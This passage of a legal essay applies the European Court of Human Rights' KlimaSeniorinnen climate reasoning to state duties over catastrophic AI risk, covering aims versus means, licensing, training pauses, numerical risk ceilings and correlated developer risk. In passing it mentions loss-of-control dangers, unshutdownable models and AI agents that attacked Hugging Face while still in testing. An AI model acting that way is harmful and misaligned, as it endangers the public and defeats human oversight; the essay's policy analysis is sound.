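The declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had far more signatories and a different emphasis. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries, again including the United States and China, signed it, that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate, and that critics thought it too generic to protect the public. Most of the declaration concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. In the text India's Ministry of External Affairs published, the signatories promised to work towards a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, according to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 emphasises international cooperation to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2026).

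A claimant could argue that governments have begun to build an inadequate track record, since they acknowledged a catastrophic danger in 2023 and were endorsing voluntary measures by industry in 2026. A government would reply, correctly, that states never turned any consensus on catastrophic risk into a commitment. But no state has withdrawn what it said at Bletchley, so the claimant could still use those statements to show that governments know of the danger.

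### The Framework Convention and the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI looks like a natural counterpart to the Paris Agreement, because it is a treaty from the same organisation as the Court, but it was not in force in June 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. All the G7 countries have signed, but by then only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, and its ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. Even if the missing states had ratified that June, the treaty could not have entered into force before October 2026.

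A claimant could still use a treaty that the state had not ratified. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about a municipal workers' union, the Court drew on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted, because they reflected a trend among European states. The Court cited that judgment in paragraph 456 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* when it explained the climate consensus.

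The content of the Framework Convention is a bigger obstacle than its status. Parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires each party to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself. For private companies, which develop nearly all frontier models, a state may either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. States can therefore comply with the treaty while providing very different levels of protection.

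The Council of Europe itself mostly discusses milder dangers. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes "ethical challenges" that could threaten human rights. On 2 October 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly spoke of "major threats" from AI, but in a resolution mainly about work and the protection of workers.

The EU AI Act is the strongest evidence of a legal commitment, because it binds 27 of the Convention's 46 states. It requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction and problems controlling AI. But the Act does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, and it does not bind the other 19 states.

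None of these instruments sets a goal comparable to the 1.5°C limit or net zero. The 1.5°C limit ties an amount of warming to the harm scientists expect from it, and net zero is a result each country can measure within its borders. The participating governments have agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which supports the premise about consensus, at least for those states. They have not agreed on a result to achieve, so the premise about a common commitment fails.

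### Whether a state's own aim could fill the gap

A claimant might look for the missing benchmark in the state's own promises. Paragraph 550(a) gives this approach some support, because it calls for measures in line with the overarching goal for "national and/or global" commitments. On a literal reading, a national commitment could be enough.

The Court did hold Switzerland to its own commitments. In December 2021, Switzerland told the other parties to the Paris Agreement that it would at least halve its emissions by 2030, on the way to neutrality in 2050. The Court compared that promise with Swiss legislation and found that the law did not cover the years from 2025 to 2030. If a government promised to keep a particular AI danger below a stated level, the Court could make the same comparison, and paragraph 550(e) would require the government to act consistently with its promise.

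Switzerland's climate commitment was part of a common international scheme, so the country could not simply choose an easier goal. A state with no international commitment on AI could lower its aim whenever it became inconvenient. If courts held governments only to their own aims, governments that set demanding aims would also face more legal risk than those that set none. The Court has held that breaking a domestic standard does not by itself breach the Convention, and that a state which fails to apply one of its own measures may still fulfil its duty by other means. A government's own aim is therefore useful evidence of what it thought necessary, but it cannot set the minimum standard the state must meet.

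The findings of the state's own experts would help a claimant more, as the 2009 assessment did in the Swiss case. Suppose a government's testing institute concluded that a certain kind of model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and the government then adopted an aim that tolerated the release of such models. That aim would be too weak on the state's own evidence, and lowering it further would not fix the problem. Not testing would avoid the problem, but it would breach the duty to assess that the Court applied in *Cannavacciuolo*.

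### A state that recognises the danger but sets no aim

A government might warn of catastrophic AI risk and fund research into it without saying what it aims to achieve. The British government was close to this position in November 2023. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers reported that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies. Neither step established which outcomes the government would refuse to accept.

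Under the climate standard, a state with no commitment would be in breach, because the reduced margin removes that option. The Court was "not convinced" that Switzerland could have an effective climate framework without quantifying its emissions. A judge could similarly reason that nobody can tell whether AI safety rules are effective without knowing what they are meant to prevent.

The government would answer that the Bletchley Declaration lets each country choose its approach and treats understanding the risks as part of the task. It could argue that a state facing a poorly understood danger acts reasonably when it studies the danger first. It might add that the Court should not treat a government more harshly for warning its people than for keeping quiet.

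Existing case law answers the point about candour. When life is at risk, the Court asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger, so silence would not protect a government for long. The rest of the defence is strong against a demand that a state reach a particular level of safety, but weak against a demand that it set some aim, because a government can say which disasters it wants to prevent before it knows how likely they are. In states where frontier developers operate, voluntary company policies would not satisfy the ordinary duty to regulate dangerous activities either.

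### A state whose aim is to lead in AI

Another government might declare that its goal is to lead the world in AI, and the Convention does not forbid that. Article 8 lists the economic well-being of the country among the grounds for limiting the right to private life, and in the *Hatton* case the Court accepted the economic value of night flights as a reason to let them continue. But pursuing leadership does not in itself protect anyone, so a state with no other aim has no protective aim. The claimant can also use the declared goal to show which interest the government prefers.

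Most governments with this ambition would say they also want AI to be safe. The goals conflict when, for example, a regulator wants to delay a domestic company's new model until testing is complete and the economics ministry objects. Under paragraph 542, protection would carry considerable weight in that dispute. Stoyanova objects that the Court never said what it was weighing climate protection against. It did not discuss the costs of cutting emissions or return to its own rule that a state need not bear a disproportionate burden. The judgment therefore gives no worked example for an AI case to follow.

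In any AI case, the government would rely heavily on the argument that restrictions reduce investment and delay medical tools, and it could cite the encouragement of innovation at the Bletchley summit. The Court would probably apply its method from *Hatton* and ask whether the government had studied the danger, listened to the people affected and explained its choice. The government would have a good defence if it could point to decisions in which safety had prevailed. Even under a wide margin, it would not have one if it had set up a safety regulator and overruled it every time.

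The government might also claim that leading in AI development protects people, because a careful country would then build the most powerful systems before a careless one did. This is a version of the race argument, which holds that a state should not restrain its developers because rivals would continue. The government would at least have to show that it was more careful than its rivals, which it could hardly do without safety rules of its own.

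### What a reduced margin for AI would require

On present evidence, a claimant could at most defend a reduced margin over whether the state adopts a protective aim, with a wide margin over how demanding that aim is. The state would have to adopt, in binding law, an aim of protecting people against mass death and loss of control from AI. The aim would have to be specific enough for a court to tell whether a given measure serves it. A promise to "keep AI safe" would be too vague, but a promise that no company in the country will release a model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon would be specific enough, even though it sets no numerical target. The aim could not fall below what the state's own experts had found necessary, and the government could lower it only in response to new evidence.

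To win even this much, the claimant would have to persuade the Court that the danger is well enough established, which is more likely to succeed for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for loss of control. The Court would also have to accept that a consensus about the stakes can limit a state's freedom even when states have made no common commitment. Paragraph 543 does not rule that out, but the Court has never said it. The argument would be easiest to make against the 31 states that took part at Bletchley, directly or through the EU.

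Requiring a state to declare a safety aim would let residents compare what the government does with what it set out to prevent. They cannot now demand such an aim, though a sceptic could object that the requirement adds little to the ordinary duty to regulate dangerous activities. Stoyanova raises a more serious worry about the climate judgment, that an abstract aim makes it easy for the Court to find a breach without asking what any particular measure would have achieved. That worry has less force here, because the Court would check only that the state had stated an aim and could support it with evidence.

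Judges could also review how much protection a state has chosen, but only if governments first agreed on a level. Governments could do this by completing the work on thresholds that they began in Seoul, or by adding a protocol to the Framework Convention that names the outcomes each party must prevent. Without that agreement, the Court would be setting AI policy for 46 countries if it picked the level itself, and Judge Eicke's complaint that it had exceeded its role would be hard to answer.

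## The wide margin: which choices count as means

Under paragraph 543 of KlimaSeniorinnen, a state that has set a protective aim has a wide margin of appreciation over how to reach it, including its operational choices and the policies it adopts "in the light of priorities and resources". If the same rule applied to AI, a government could choose between licensing developers and making them pay for any harm they cause. Residents could not win in Strasbourg merely by showing that most experts preferred the other option. Much would therefore depend on whether the judges saw a disputed decision as one about means or aims.

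### What the margin protects

In paragraph 538, the European Court of Human Rights collects rules from older environmental cases. Judges are not meant to determine exactly what the authorities should have done, but they can check whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests. They must also allow for the choices officials have to make with limited money and staff. If an AI law required yearly inspections and a regulator short of inspectors replaced them with continuous remote monitoring, the state would have departed from its own law. It might not have breached the Convention, however, because the monitoring could protect people just as well.

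The extent of the duty also depends on where a threat comes from and how far the state can reduce it. A plea of limited resources is therefore less convincing for AI than for a natural disaster, because a state can inspect the companies that develop frontier models on its territory but cannot stop a storm. A regulator may struggle to hire people who understand the models, since developers pay far more than governments do. That would excuse a slow start more easily than years of neglect, because the state could fund supervision by charging the companies.

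### The Swiss referendum of 2021

In December 2017 the Swiss government proposed a law to cut emissions to half their 1990 level by 2030, with a 30 per cent cut made at home and the rest achieved through measures abroad. Voters rejected the bill in June 2021. The government claimed that they had objected only to the means, and the Court did not dispute this. In paragraph 561 it repeated that states have a wide margin in choosing means, but it still counted the resulting gap in the law against Switzerland.

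Parliament partly filled the gap that December by requiring a cut of 1.5 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. From 2022, up to a quarter of the cut could come from measures abroad. The Court objected that the law stopped in 2024, but not to the use of foreign measures. A new Climate Act, which voters approved in June 2023, set targets only from 2031. It left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time", and the judges had difficulty accepting that this was enough.

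The women's association had submitted studies criticising Swiss climate measures, and the government had dismissed the studies as subjective. The Court found it unnecessary to decide whether any measure was badly chosen. It ruled against Switzerland because the framework had "critical lacunae" and the authorities had not acted in good time or consistently. The judgment does not specify which margin Switzerland had exceeded. The missing targets fall under the reduced margin. But the wide margin could not have justified Switzerland's conduct either, since it covers the choice of how to reach a target, and for some years Switzerland had no target.

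An AI case could follow the same course. If a parliament or the voters rejected a bill to license AI developers, that would be a legitimate decision about means. But if the country had no other binding protection, the government could not keep citing the vote and would have to propose something else, such as compulsory testing with a power to block a model's release. A law that allowed a minister to make safety rules would not be enough if the minister never made any.

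### Sorting the instruments

A workable test for telling means from aims is whether the state could replace an instrument with another and still promise people the same degree of protection from the same harm. If it could, the instrument is a means. The Court has not used this test, but the test fits paragraph 543, which refers to means "designed to achieve those objectives". It also partly answers Stoyanova's objection that a claimant can turn any means into an aim by describing it more abstractly. A state that replaced compulsory testing with strict licensing could still promise that no company would release a model that helps people make biological weapons, so testing is a means however the claimant describes it.

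A means is not always optional. Under the duty to regulate dangerous activities, a state may choose the form that its rules on licensing, security and supervision take, but it may not leave them out. The same is true of studying the danger first. Applied to the main proposals for regulating frontier AI, the test gives these results:

| Instrument | Aim or means | Limit on the state's choice |
|---|---|---|
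| Licensing: a company needs permission to train or release a model | Means | The state might use compulsory notification instead, but some rule must govern how the activity starts |
| Mandatory audits: outsiders check a developer's safety work | Means | The state chooses who checks and how often, but must have the danger assessed |
| Liability: developers pay for harm they cause | Means | Unlikely to be enough alone, because payment comes after the harm |
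| Compute threshold: rules apply above a set amount of computing power used in training | Means | The threshold must not exclude the models that create the danger |
| Incident reporting: companies tell the authorities about failures | Means | Without it, the authorities need another way to learn of failures |
| Security rules: companies protect model weights from theft | Means | The state chooses the standard, but cannot leave security unregulated |
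| Deployment ban: companies may not release certain models | Either | Depends on how the law defines the banned models |
| Pause on training | Means | Might become unavoidable if nothing else could achieve the aim |

Liability is the clearest case of a means that a state may choose but could hardly rely on alone. The threat of damages makes companies careful about harms they could afford to compensate. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and after a permanent loss of control over AI there might be no working court to sue in.

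Compute thresholds are means, though they can be mistaken for aims because, like climate targets, they are numbers. A carbon budget limits the emissions that cause the damage, whereas a compute threshold only determines which companies have to follow the rules. A large model may be harmless, and as methods improve, developers may get dangerous abilities from less computing power. A government that never adjusted its threshold would gradually exempt the models it meant to control.

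A deployment ban can be either an aim or a means. A law that forbids the release of any model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon states an aim, because it names the outcome the state has promised to prevent. A law that forbids the publication of model weights above a certain size is a means, because the state could pursue the same protection in another way, such as by requiring tests before publication. A government could therefore repeal the second ban quite freely if it put something comparable in its place, but it would need new evidence to justify repealing the first, because that would reduce what it had promised.

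### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A regulator that approves models needs a ceiling on acceptable risk. Under the replacement test, that ceiling is an aim, even though regulators of aviation and nuclear power write numerical ceilings into technical rules. If a government raised its ceiling for mass death from a one-in-a-million chance each year to one in a thousand, the inspectors and fines could stay the same, but people would have much less protection.

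The Swiss case offers a parallel. The association estimated that, on an equal share per person from 2020, Switzerland could still emit 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C, or 0.33 billion tonnes for an 83 per cent chance. Scientists can calculate both figures, but they cannot settle through science whether people should accept a one-in-three chance of failure or only one in six. The Court cited the estimates and did not choose between them.

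Under paragraph 549 of KlimaSeniorinnen, climate targets must form part of a state's binding regulatory framework. By analogy, a government could not leave the ceiling on AI risk to each company's own safety policy, or let a technical committee set it without public explanation. Without an internationally agreed ceiling, judges could rarely find a particular number too high, but they could require a public authority to choose it openly and give reasons.

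Measuring the risk is closer to a choice of means. Officials need freedom to decide which tests to run and how to combine the results. But a regulator could weaken protection without changing the official ceiling, by switching to an easier test. A court would therefore have to ask how a technical change affects the level of protection, even if the government calls it a matter of method.

### A pause as the only measure that would work

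Some people who fear a loss of control argue that nobody knows how to make much more capable models safe, so only a pause on training them would protect the public. In a human rights case, they would argue that the state must pursue its protective aim effectively and that nothing short of a pause can achieve it. If both claims are true, the state has no real choice of means.

In the closest decision, *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against three individuals and an environmental organisation who had sought a ban on selling fossil fuels from fixed dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel. The responsible minister had refused because Austrian trade law gave her no power to force a switch to clean energy. The Austrian Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, but added that a state's margin does not cover a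 complete lack of protective measures or manifestly inadequate ones.

The Strasbourg judges declared the complaint inadmissible, partly because the individuals had not proved that climate change affected them personally. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) quotes the passage that matters most for AI, in which the Court denied that Article 8 guarantees "a right to a specific mitigation measure by a specific State body" under a law the applicant chose. A commentary on the ECHR Blog (2025) concludes that the decision rules out fossil fuel bans based on human rights. Judge Pavli, in Verfassungsblog, attributes the outcome to the Court's main concern, a state's total progress in cutting emissions. States may decide which sacrifices to make to achieve that progress.

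His explanation fits climate change better than AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide saved on heating has the same effect on the climate as a tonne saved on transport, so a state that rejects one measure can make up for it with another. Safeguards against a loss of control may not be interchangeable. For example, better incident reporting would not compensate for a model that nobody could shut down. The Austrian applicants had also asked, as an alternative, for "other appropriate and equally effective measures", so they had not claimed that only a ban could work. The Court has not yet decided a case in which a state had no alternative measures left.

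A claimant seeking a pause would still have to prove that no alternative exists, and experts dispute that. The government would propose stricter testing, better containment or slower growth in model size. It could also cite *Athanassoglou*, the nuclear power case, to argue that the choice belongs to each state. A further objection, that foreign rivals would carry on training, concerns how much one state can achieve, not whether a pause is a means.

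The claim would be much stronger if the state had supplied the proof itself. For example, a law might forbid training any model whose risk exceeds a stated ceiling, and a government testing institute might report that no available safeguard can keep the next generation of models below it. A government that still let the training go ahead would contradict its own framework, and paragraph 550(e) requires states to act consistently. The Court could find a breach without ordering a pause, leaving the state to decide whether to refuse individual licences, cap companies' computing power or suspend all large training runs. It would also be harder to call the burden disproportionate than it was in Austria, where a fossil fuel ban would have affected most households. A training pause would directly restrict only a few companies, although the public would wait longer for any benefits of the new models.

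### Reviewing one project: Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway

Most decisions about AI will concern a particular model. The nearest precedent is *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025). In that case the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Norway's 2016 decision to give companies ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that Norway had not properly assessed the climate effects, including emissions from burning the exported fuel. The Court admitted only the organisations' complaint, because the six individuals did not qualify as victims.

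Norway approves petroleum projects in three stages. The government first opens an area of sea, after a broad assessment and a public consultation. It then licenses companies to explore, for which the law requires no further assessment. Before a company may extract anything, the government must approve its development plan, and the company normally has to assess the environmental effects first. Norway's Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that the authorities could wait until the last stage to consider emissions from burning exported petroleum.

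The Strasbourg judges declined to rule on Norwegian petroleum policy as a whole, including the failure to phase out production, because the organisations had challenged only these licences in the Norwegian courts. They rejected the government's argument that the link between the licences and climate harm was hypothetical, because companies cannot extract oil without exploring first and the need for further permits did not break the causal link. It did not matter that the companies had since given up all ten licences, because people's right to information about a risk exists to help prevent the harm and does not depend on the harm occurring.

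The Court then set out what a state must do before it authorises an activity that could seriously harm people through climate change. It must carry out an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment in good faith, based on the best available science. For petroleum production, this includes at least three things:

- an estimate of the emissions the project will cause, at home and abroad;
- a judgment by the public authorities on whether the project is compatible with the state's climate obligations;
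- informed public consultation while all options are still open and the state can still prevent the pollution at its source.

Norway's licensing process had not been fully comprehensive, but the Court unanimously found no violation. An explorer had no right to expect permission to extract, so the authorities could still repair the omission at the last stage. The Court also relied on the government's official assurance that it would assess the emissions from burning the fuel for every new development plan. This required some trust, because ministers had apparently approved several earlier projects without such an assessment. The Court warned that widespread use of waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of assessing projects in advance.

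Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, object that the Court mentioned only the wide margin from KlimaSeniorinnen. They argue that treating the licences purely as means separated individual projects from the climate targets they might defeat, and risked making "fix it later" normal. The criticism is partly fair, because the judges did not themselves ask whether more oil exploration was compatible with the 1.5°C limit. But they noted that Norway already had national climate goals, and they required the authorities to check each production project against the state's obligations before approving it. The government must therefore still assess whether a project is compatible with the targets, and the Court will check that it has done so.

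A court following this approach would ask whether the authorities had found out what an AI model could do, compared the results with the state's own protective aim, and consulted the public while they could still refuse permission. It would not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. The developer could run the tests, as Norwegian oil companies prepare their own assessments, provided the law required reliable and up-to-date information and a public authority reached its own conclusion.

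The timing of the assessment is a harder question. A trained model can cause harm before anyone releases it, whereas oil stays underground until a company extracts it. This difference weakens the argument a government might make that training is like exploring for oil, since nobody knows in advance exactly what either will produce, and that a full assessment can therefore wait until release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Thieves could also steal a model's weights, and a company might use a powerful model internally and never apply to release it. A state that assessed models only at release would be too late to catch these dangers.

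Norway's system suggests a solution, because the Court judged the sequence of approvals as a whole and did not require each stage to be complete. Before training, a company could show how it would contain the model and protect its weights, which it can plan without knowing the model's abilities. Those abilities would then be tested before the company used the model internally or released it. Each approval would have to leave the authorities free to refuse the next one. Exemptions for a favoured national company would raise the same objection as Norway's waivers.

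AI developers may argue that each new model adds little danger because similar models are already available. The Norwegian judgment also bears on this argument. The Court noted that EU rules prohibit assessing petroleum projects one by one in a way that ignores their combined emissions. A regulator that compared each AI model only with the one before could approve a series of small increases in risk that together exceeded the level the state had meant to accept.

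## Quantified targets: what could stand in for a carbon budget

A regulator can notice that small increases in risk are adding up only if it has a total to compare them with. In climate policy, that total is the carbon budget, and Switzerland's failure to set one was among the main reasons it lost at the European Court of Human Rights. Whether a government could set an equivalent for catastrophic AI risk depends on what the Court required and why a carbon budget works.

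### What the Court required

Under paragraph 550(a) of KlimaSeniorinnen, a state must adopt general measures that specify a target timeline for carbon neutrality, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. For the same period, it must specify its remaining carbon budget or use "another equivalent method of quantification" of future emissions. The figures must be in line with the overarching goal of national or global climate commitments.

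The Court left the size of the budget and the method of calculation to each state. In paragraph 570 it said it was not convinced an effective framework could exist without quantifying national emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise". A state could presumably meet this requirement by setting yearly ceilings until neutrality, since these would add up to a total. In paragraph 572 the Court objected to the absence of any domestic measure "attempting to quantify" the Swiss budget, which suggests that an honest but imperfect attempt would have helped Switzerland.

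States have less freedom over the timeline. The Court's deadline for net neutrality, about three decades, roughly matches the IPCC's scenarios with a better than even chance of staying within 1.5°C. A higher chance requires a smaller carbon budget and an earlier date. In its 2018 report, the IPCC estimated that the world had about thirty years to reach neutrality for an even chance, and about twenty for a two-thirds chance. The Court did not discuss what chance a state should aim for, so a government could apparently meet the Court's date while accepting a considerable risk of missing the temperature limit.

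It is unclear whether the lack of a quantified carbon budget would have been enough for a breach by itself. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz argues in its *Communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2025), a submission to the Committee of Ministers, that the budget is the core of a state's duty. But paragraph 573 of the judgment lists the failure to quantify as one of several "critical lacunae", along with the missed 2020 target and the slow legislation. Paragraph 551 adds that the Court will judge a state's record as a whole, so one shortcoming does not necessarily amount to a breach. By the same reasoning, a state with strict licensing and thorough testing of AI models might comply without a quantified target.

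### How the applicants reached the Swiss figure

The association's two estimates of what Switzerland could still emit started from the IPCC's global budget. From the beginning of 2020, the world could emit another 400 billion tonnes for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C, or 300 billion tonnes for an 83 per cent chance. The applicants then gave Switzerland a share equal to its share of the world's population, which their experts put at 0.1099 per cent:

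- 400 billion tonnes × 0.1099 per cent = 0.44 billion tonnes (67 per cent chance)
- 300 billion tonnes × 0.1099 per cent = 0.33 billion tonnes (83 per cent chance)

They compared these amounts with the country's plans. If Switzerland cut its emissions by 34 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040, it would use up the larger budget around 2034 and the smaller one around 2030. Swiss law set a target of neutrality by 2050, so the country planned to keep emitting for well over a decade after using up its share.

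The applicants argued that this way of sharing the carbon budget was too generous to Switzerland, a wealthy country with a long history of emissions. They asked for emissions cuts of 160 to 200 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030. A country can cut by more than 100 per cent only if it pays for reductions elsewhere or removes carbon from the air.

In paragraph 569 the Court observed that the Swiss strategy allowed more emissions than "even" the equal-share approach would permit. It did not declare that share, 0.44 billion tonnes, to be the legal limit. The Court could leave open how to divide a global effort fairly among states because Switzerland exceeded its share under a lenient rule.

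### The Swiss objection and the Court's answer

The Swiss government replied that no established method existed for working out a country's carbon budget or its fair share. It relied on a 2012 policy brief, and said its climate policy came close to a budget approach because it had set reduction targets and was on course for neutrality. It dismissed the studies that quantified the Swiss share as partly subjective.

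The Court rejected this defence in paragraphs 570 and 571. It noted that the IPCC had stressed the importance of carbon budgets, and that a state's pledges under the Paris Agreement could hardly make up for not having one. It also cited the German Constitutional Court, which had rejected the argument that a national budget was impossible to determine, pointing to the principle in the climate treaties that states act on the basis of equity and according to their capabilities. EU climate law, the Court added, provides for indicative budgets.

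The applicants' experts applied the method in the government's own policy brief to the IPCC's latest global figure and arrived at 381 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from the start of 2022. Switzerland would use up that amount between 2030 and 2033 under its targets. The government's preferred method could therefore produce a budget, and because the government had written the method down, the experts could also criticise its flaws.

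The government was right that the methods give different results. The association and Greenpeace later commissioned experts, who found that from 2023 Switzerland had 0.26 billion tonnes left, 0.09 billion tonnes or nothing, depending on the sharing rule. In Germany, one group of complainants claimed a national budget of 3.465 billion tonnes from 2020 based on population, according to the order of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (the Constitutional Court). The German judges objected that the law did not specify emission cuts after 2030 in enough detail, but they did not find that the legislature had broken its duty to protect people from climate change. Buser (2022) argues that uncertainty about the allowable budget limited what the judges could require.

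Neither court accepted disagreement about method as an excuse for having no figure, and neither imposed one. A government sued over AI would have a stronger version of the Swiss objection, because climate experts disagreed about how to divide a global total that the IPCC had already estimated, whereas AI experts have no agreed total to divide.

### What makes a carbon budget work

A carbon budget counts a physical quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne from a Swiss boiler warms the planet as much as a tonne from a Polish power station. The IPCC has found, with high confidence, a near-linear relationship between total emissions and the warming they cause. Officials can therefore add up emissions, subtract them from the global budget and divide what remains.

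States also measure their emissions and keep inventories of them, so a court can see whether a country has met its targets. Finally, the IPCC, a body that governments accept, assesses the global carbon budget.

Carbon budgets are not exact. The IPCC gave only medium confidence to the budgets in its 2018 report, and gases other than carbon dioxide affect how much carbon dioxide can still be emitted. The Court relied on carbon budgets anyway, so a numerical target for AI would not have to be exact either.

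A carbon budget also converts a politically chosen temperature limit, and an accepted chance of exceeding it, into tonnes of emissions that officials can count. An AI equivalent would need a publicly chosen level of protection, an accepted way to translate that level into something observable, and a reliable way to observe it.

### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

The most direct substitute for a carbon budget would be a risk target, a numerical ceiling on the probability of a defined harm or on a measurable proxy for that probability. For example, a government might declare that the chance of a developer's models causing mass death must not exceed one in 10,000 a year.

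Several industries already work with ceilings of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews them for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

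Between two such limits, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this principle vague, but the arrangement fits the Court's distinction between aims and means quite well, because the public authority fixes the upper limit and leaves room for judgment about costs below it.

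These examples show that regulators can set numerical limits for rare disasters, but not which number is right. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey which found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British regulators set the first figure for the transport of dangerous substances, and the Swiss environment office set the second for tunnels and fixed installations. Switzerland had therefore committed itself to a very precise accident limit, even though it thought a carbon budget too uncertain. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from what each limit covers, since a limit for one installation should be lower than a limit for a whole activity.

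A government would therefore have to define what it was counting before it chose a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might suit AI companies, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. American nuclear rules measure individual risk among people within one mile of a plant and risk to society among people within 50 miles, but a model can cause harm anywhere.

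A risk ceiling should also depend on how many scenarios it covers. US rocket launch rules used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about their sum. An AI ceiling that covered only biological weapons would likewise have to be lower than one that also covered cyberattacks and loss of control.

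Koessler and colleagues also ask what baseline a model's risk should be measured against. Terrorists could try to make a pathogen without AI, so it seems natural to count only the risk that a new model adds, but that amount depends on whether the baseline includes models that competitors have already released. Suppose it does, and five companies release similar models one after another. The first adds a noticeable risk and the other four can each claim to add almost none, even if the first company would not have released its model had it expected to be the only one. Carbon accounting avoids this problem because a tonne counts the same regardless of who else is emitting.

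### Ten developers over ten years

Even with a ceiling for each developer, the total risk depends on the number of developers and years. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years there are 100 chances of a catastrophe, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

If ten developers each pose an independent risk of one in 1,000 a year, their combined risk over a decade is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. At one in 10,000 a year, it is about 1 per cent. Adding the hundred annual risks would give 10 per cent and 1 per cent, so small independent risks can be added almost like tonnes of carbon. A government that would accept no more than a 1 per cent risk per decade from ten developers could therefore allow each of them one in 10,000 a year. If ten more developers entered the market under the same limit, the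 total would roughly double. To stay within 1 per cent, the government would have to lower each developer's limit or restrict the number of developers.

These figures can be compared with existing safety limits. If a catastrophe would kill one resident in ten, ten developers with an annual risk of one in 1,000 each would together expose each resident to a risk of death of about one in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. At one in 10,000 each, the developers would together be at that level. The comparison is rough and lenient towards AI, because regulators commonly set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

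Another weakness of a constant yearly ceiling is that risk keeps accumulating. One developer that stayed at one in 1,000 for a century would reach the same 9.5 per cent as ten developers in a decade. The climate standard avoids the equivalent problem by requiring emissions to fall to net zero. An AI ceiling has no comparable end point short of stopping frontier development altogether, but it could decline. If one developer's ceiling started at one in 1,000 and halved every five years, its yearly risks would add up to about 1 per cent over all future years.

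The developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, because companies use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and often rely on the same kinds of tests. In the extreme case, a single flaw would cause all ten to fail at the same time.

| Yearly risk for each developer | Ten-year risk if failures are independent | Ten-year risk if all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
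| 1 in 100 | 63% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If each developer's own risk stays the same, correlation between their failures lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because the failures happen on fewer occasions. But ten failures at once would be much harder to contain than one, so the outcome could be worse even though it is less likely.

The greater danger is a mistake shared by all the estimates. Suppose that all ten developers report an annual risk of one in 10,000 based on the same testing method, which has a one in 20 chance of missing a dangerous ability. If it does miss one, the true annual risk for each developer is one in 100. The ten-year probability is then 0.95 × 1.0 per cent + 0.05 × 63.4 per cent, or about 4 per cent. That is about four times what the reported figures imply, and more than three quarters of it comes from the possibility that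 the test is wrong.

If one expert puts the yearly risk at one in 1,000 and others put it ten times higher or ten times lower, the ten-year total could be anywhere from 1 to 63 per cent. Averaging the estimates does not resolve the disagreement, because the highest one dominates the result. Someone who considered all three equally likely would arrive at about 25 per cent.

Experience would not resolve the disagreement quickly either. Even if ten developers each had a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 37 per cent chance that a decade passed without one. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the yearly risk per developer was below one in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which ten developers would take three centuries to accumulate. A regulator can look up a country's emissions for last year,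 but cannot tell from a clean record whether a company was careful or took a large risk and was lucky.

### Capability thresholds, safeguard tests and compute caps

Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so a government might measure something closer to the causes, just as a carbon budget is set in emissions rather than heat deaths.

A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, that requires a developer to add safety measures or stop once a model has it. Testers can check for abilities more reliably than they can estimate the risk of catastrophe. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A threshold chosen without regard to the likelihood of harm could be far too strict for one danger and too lax for another.

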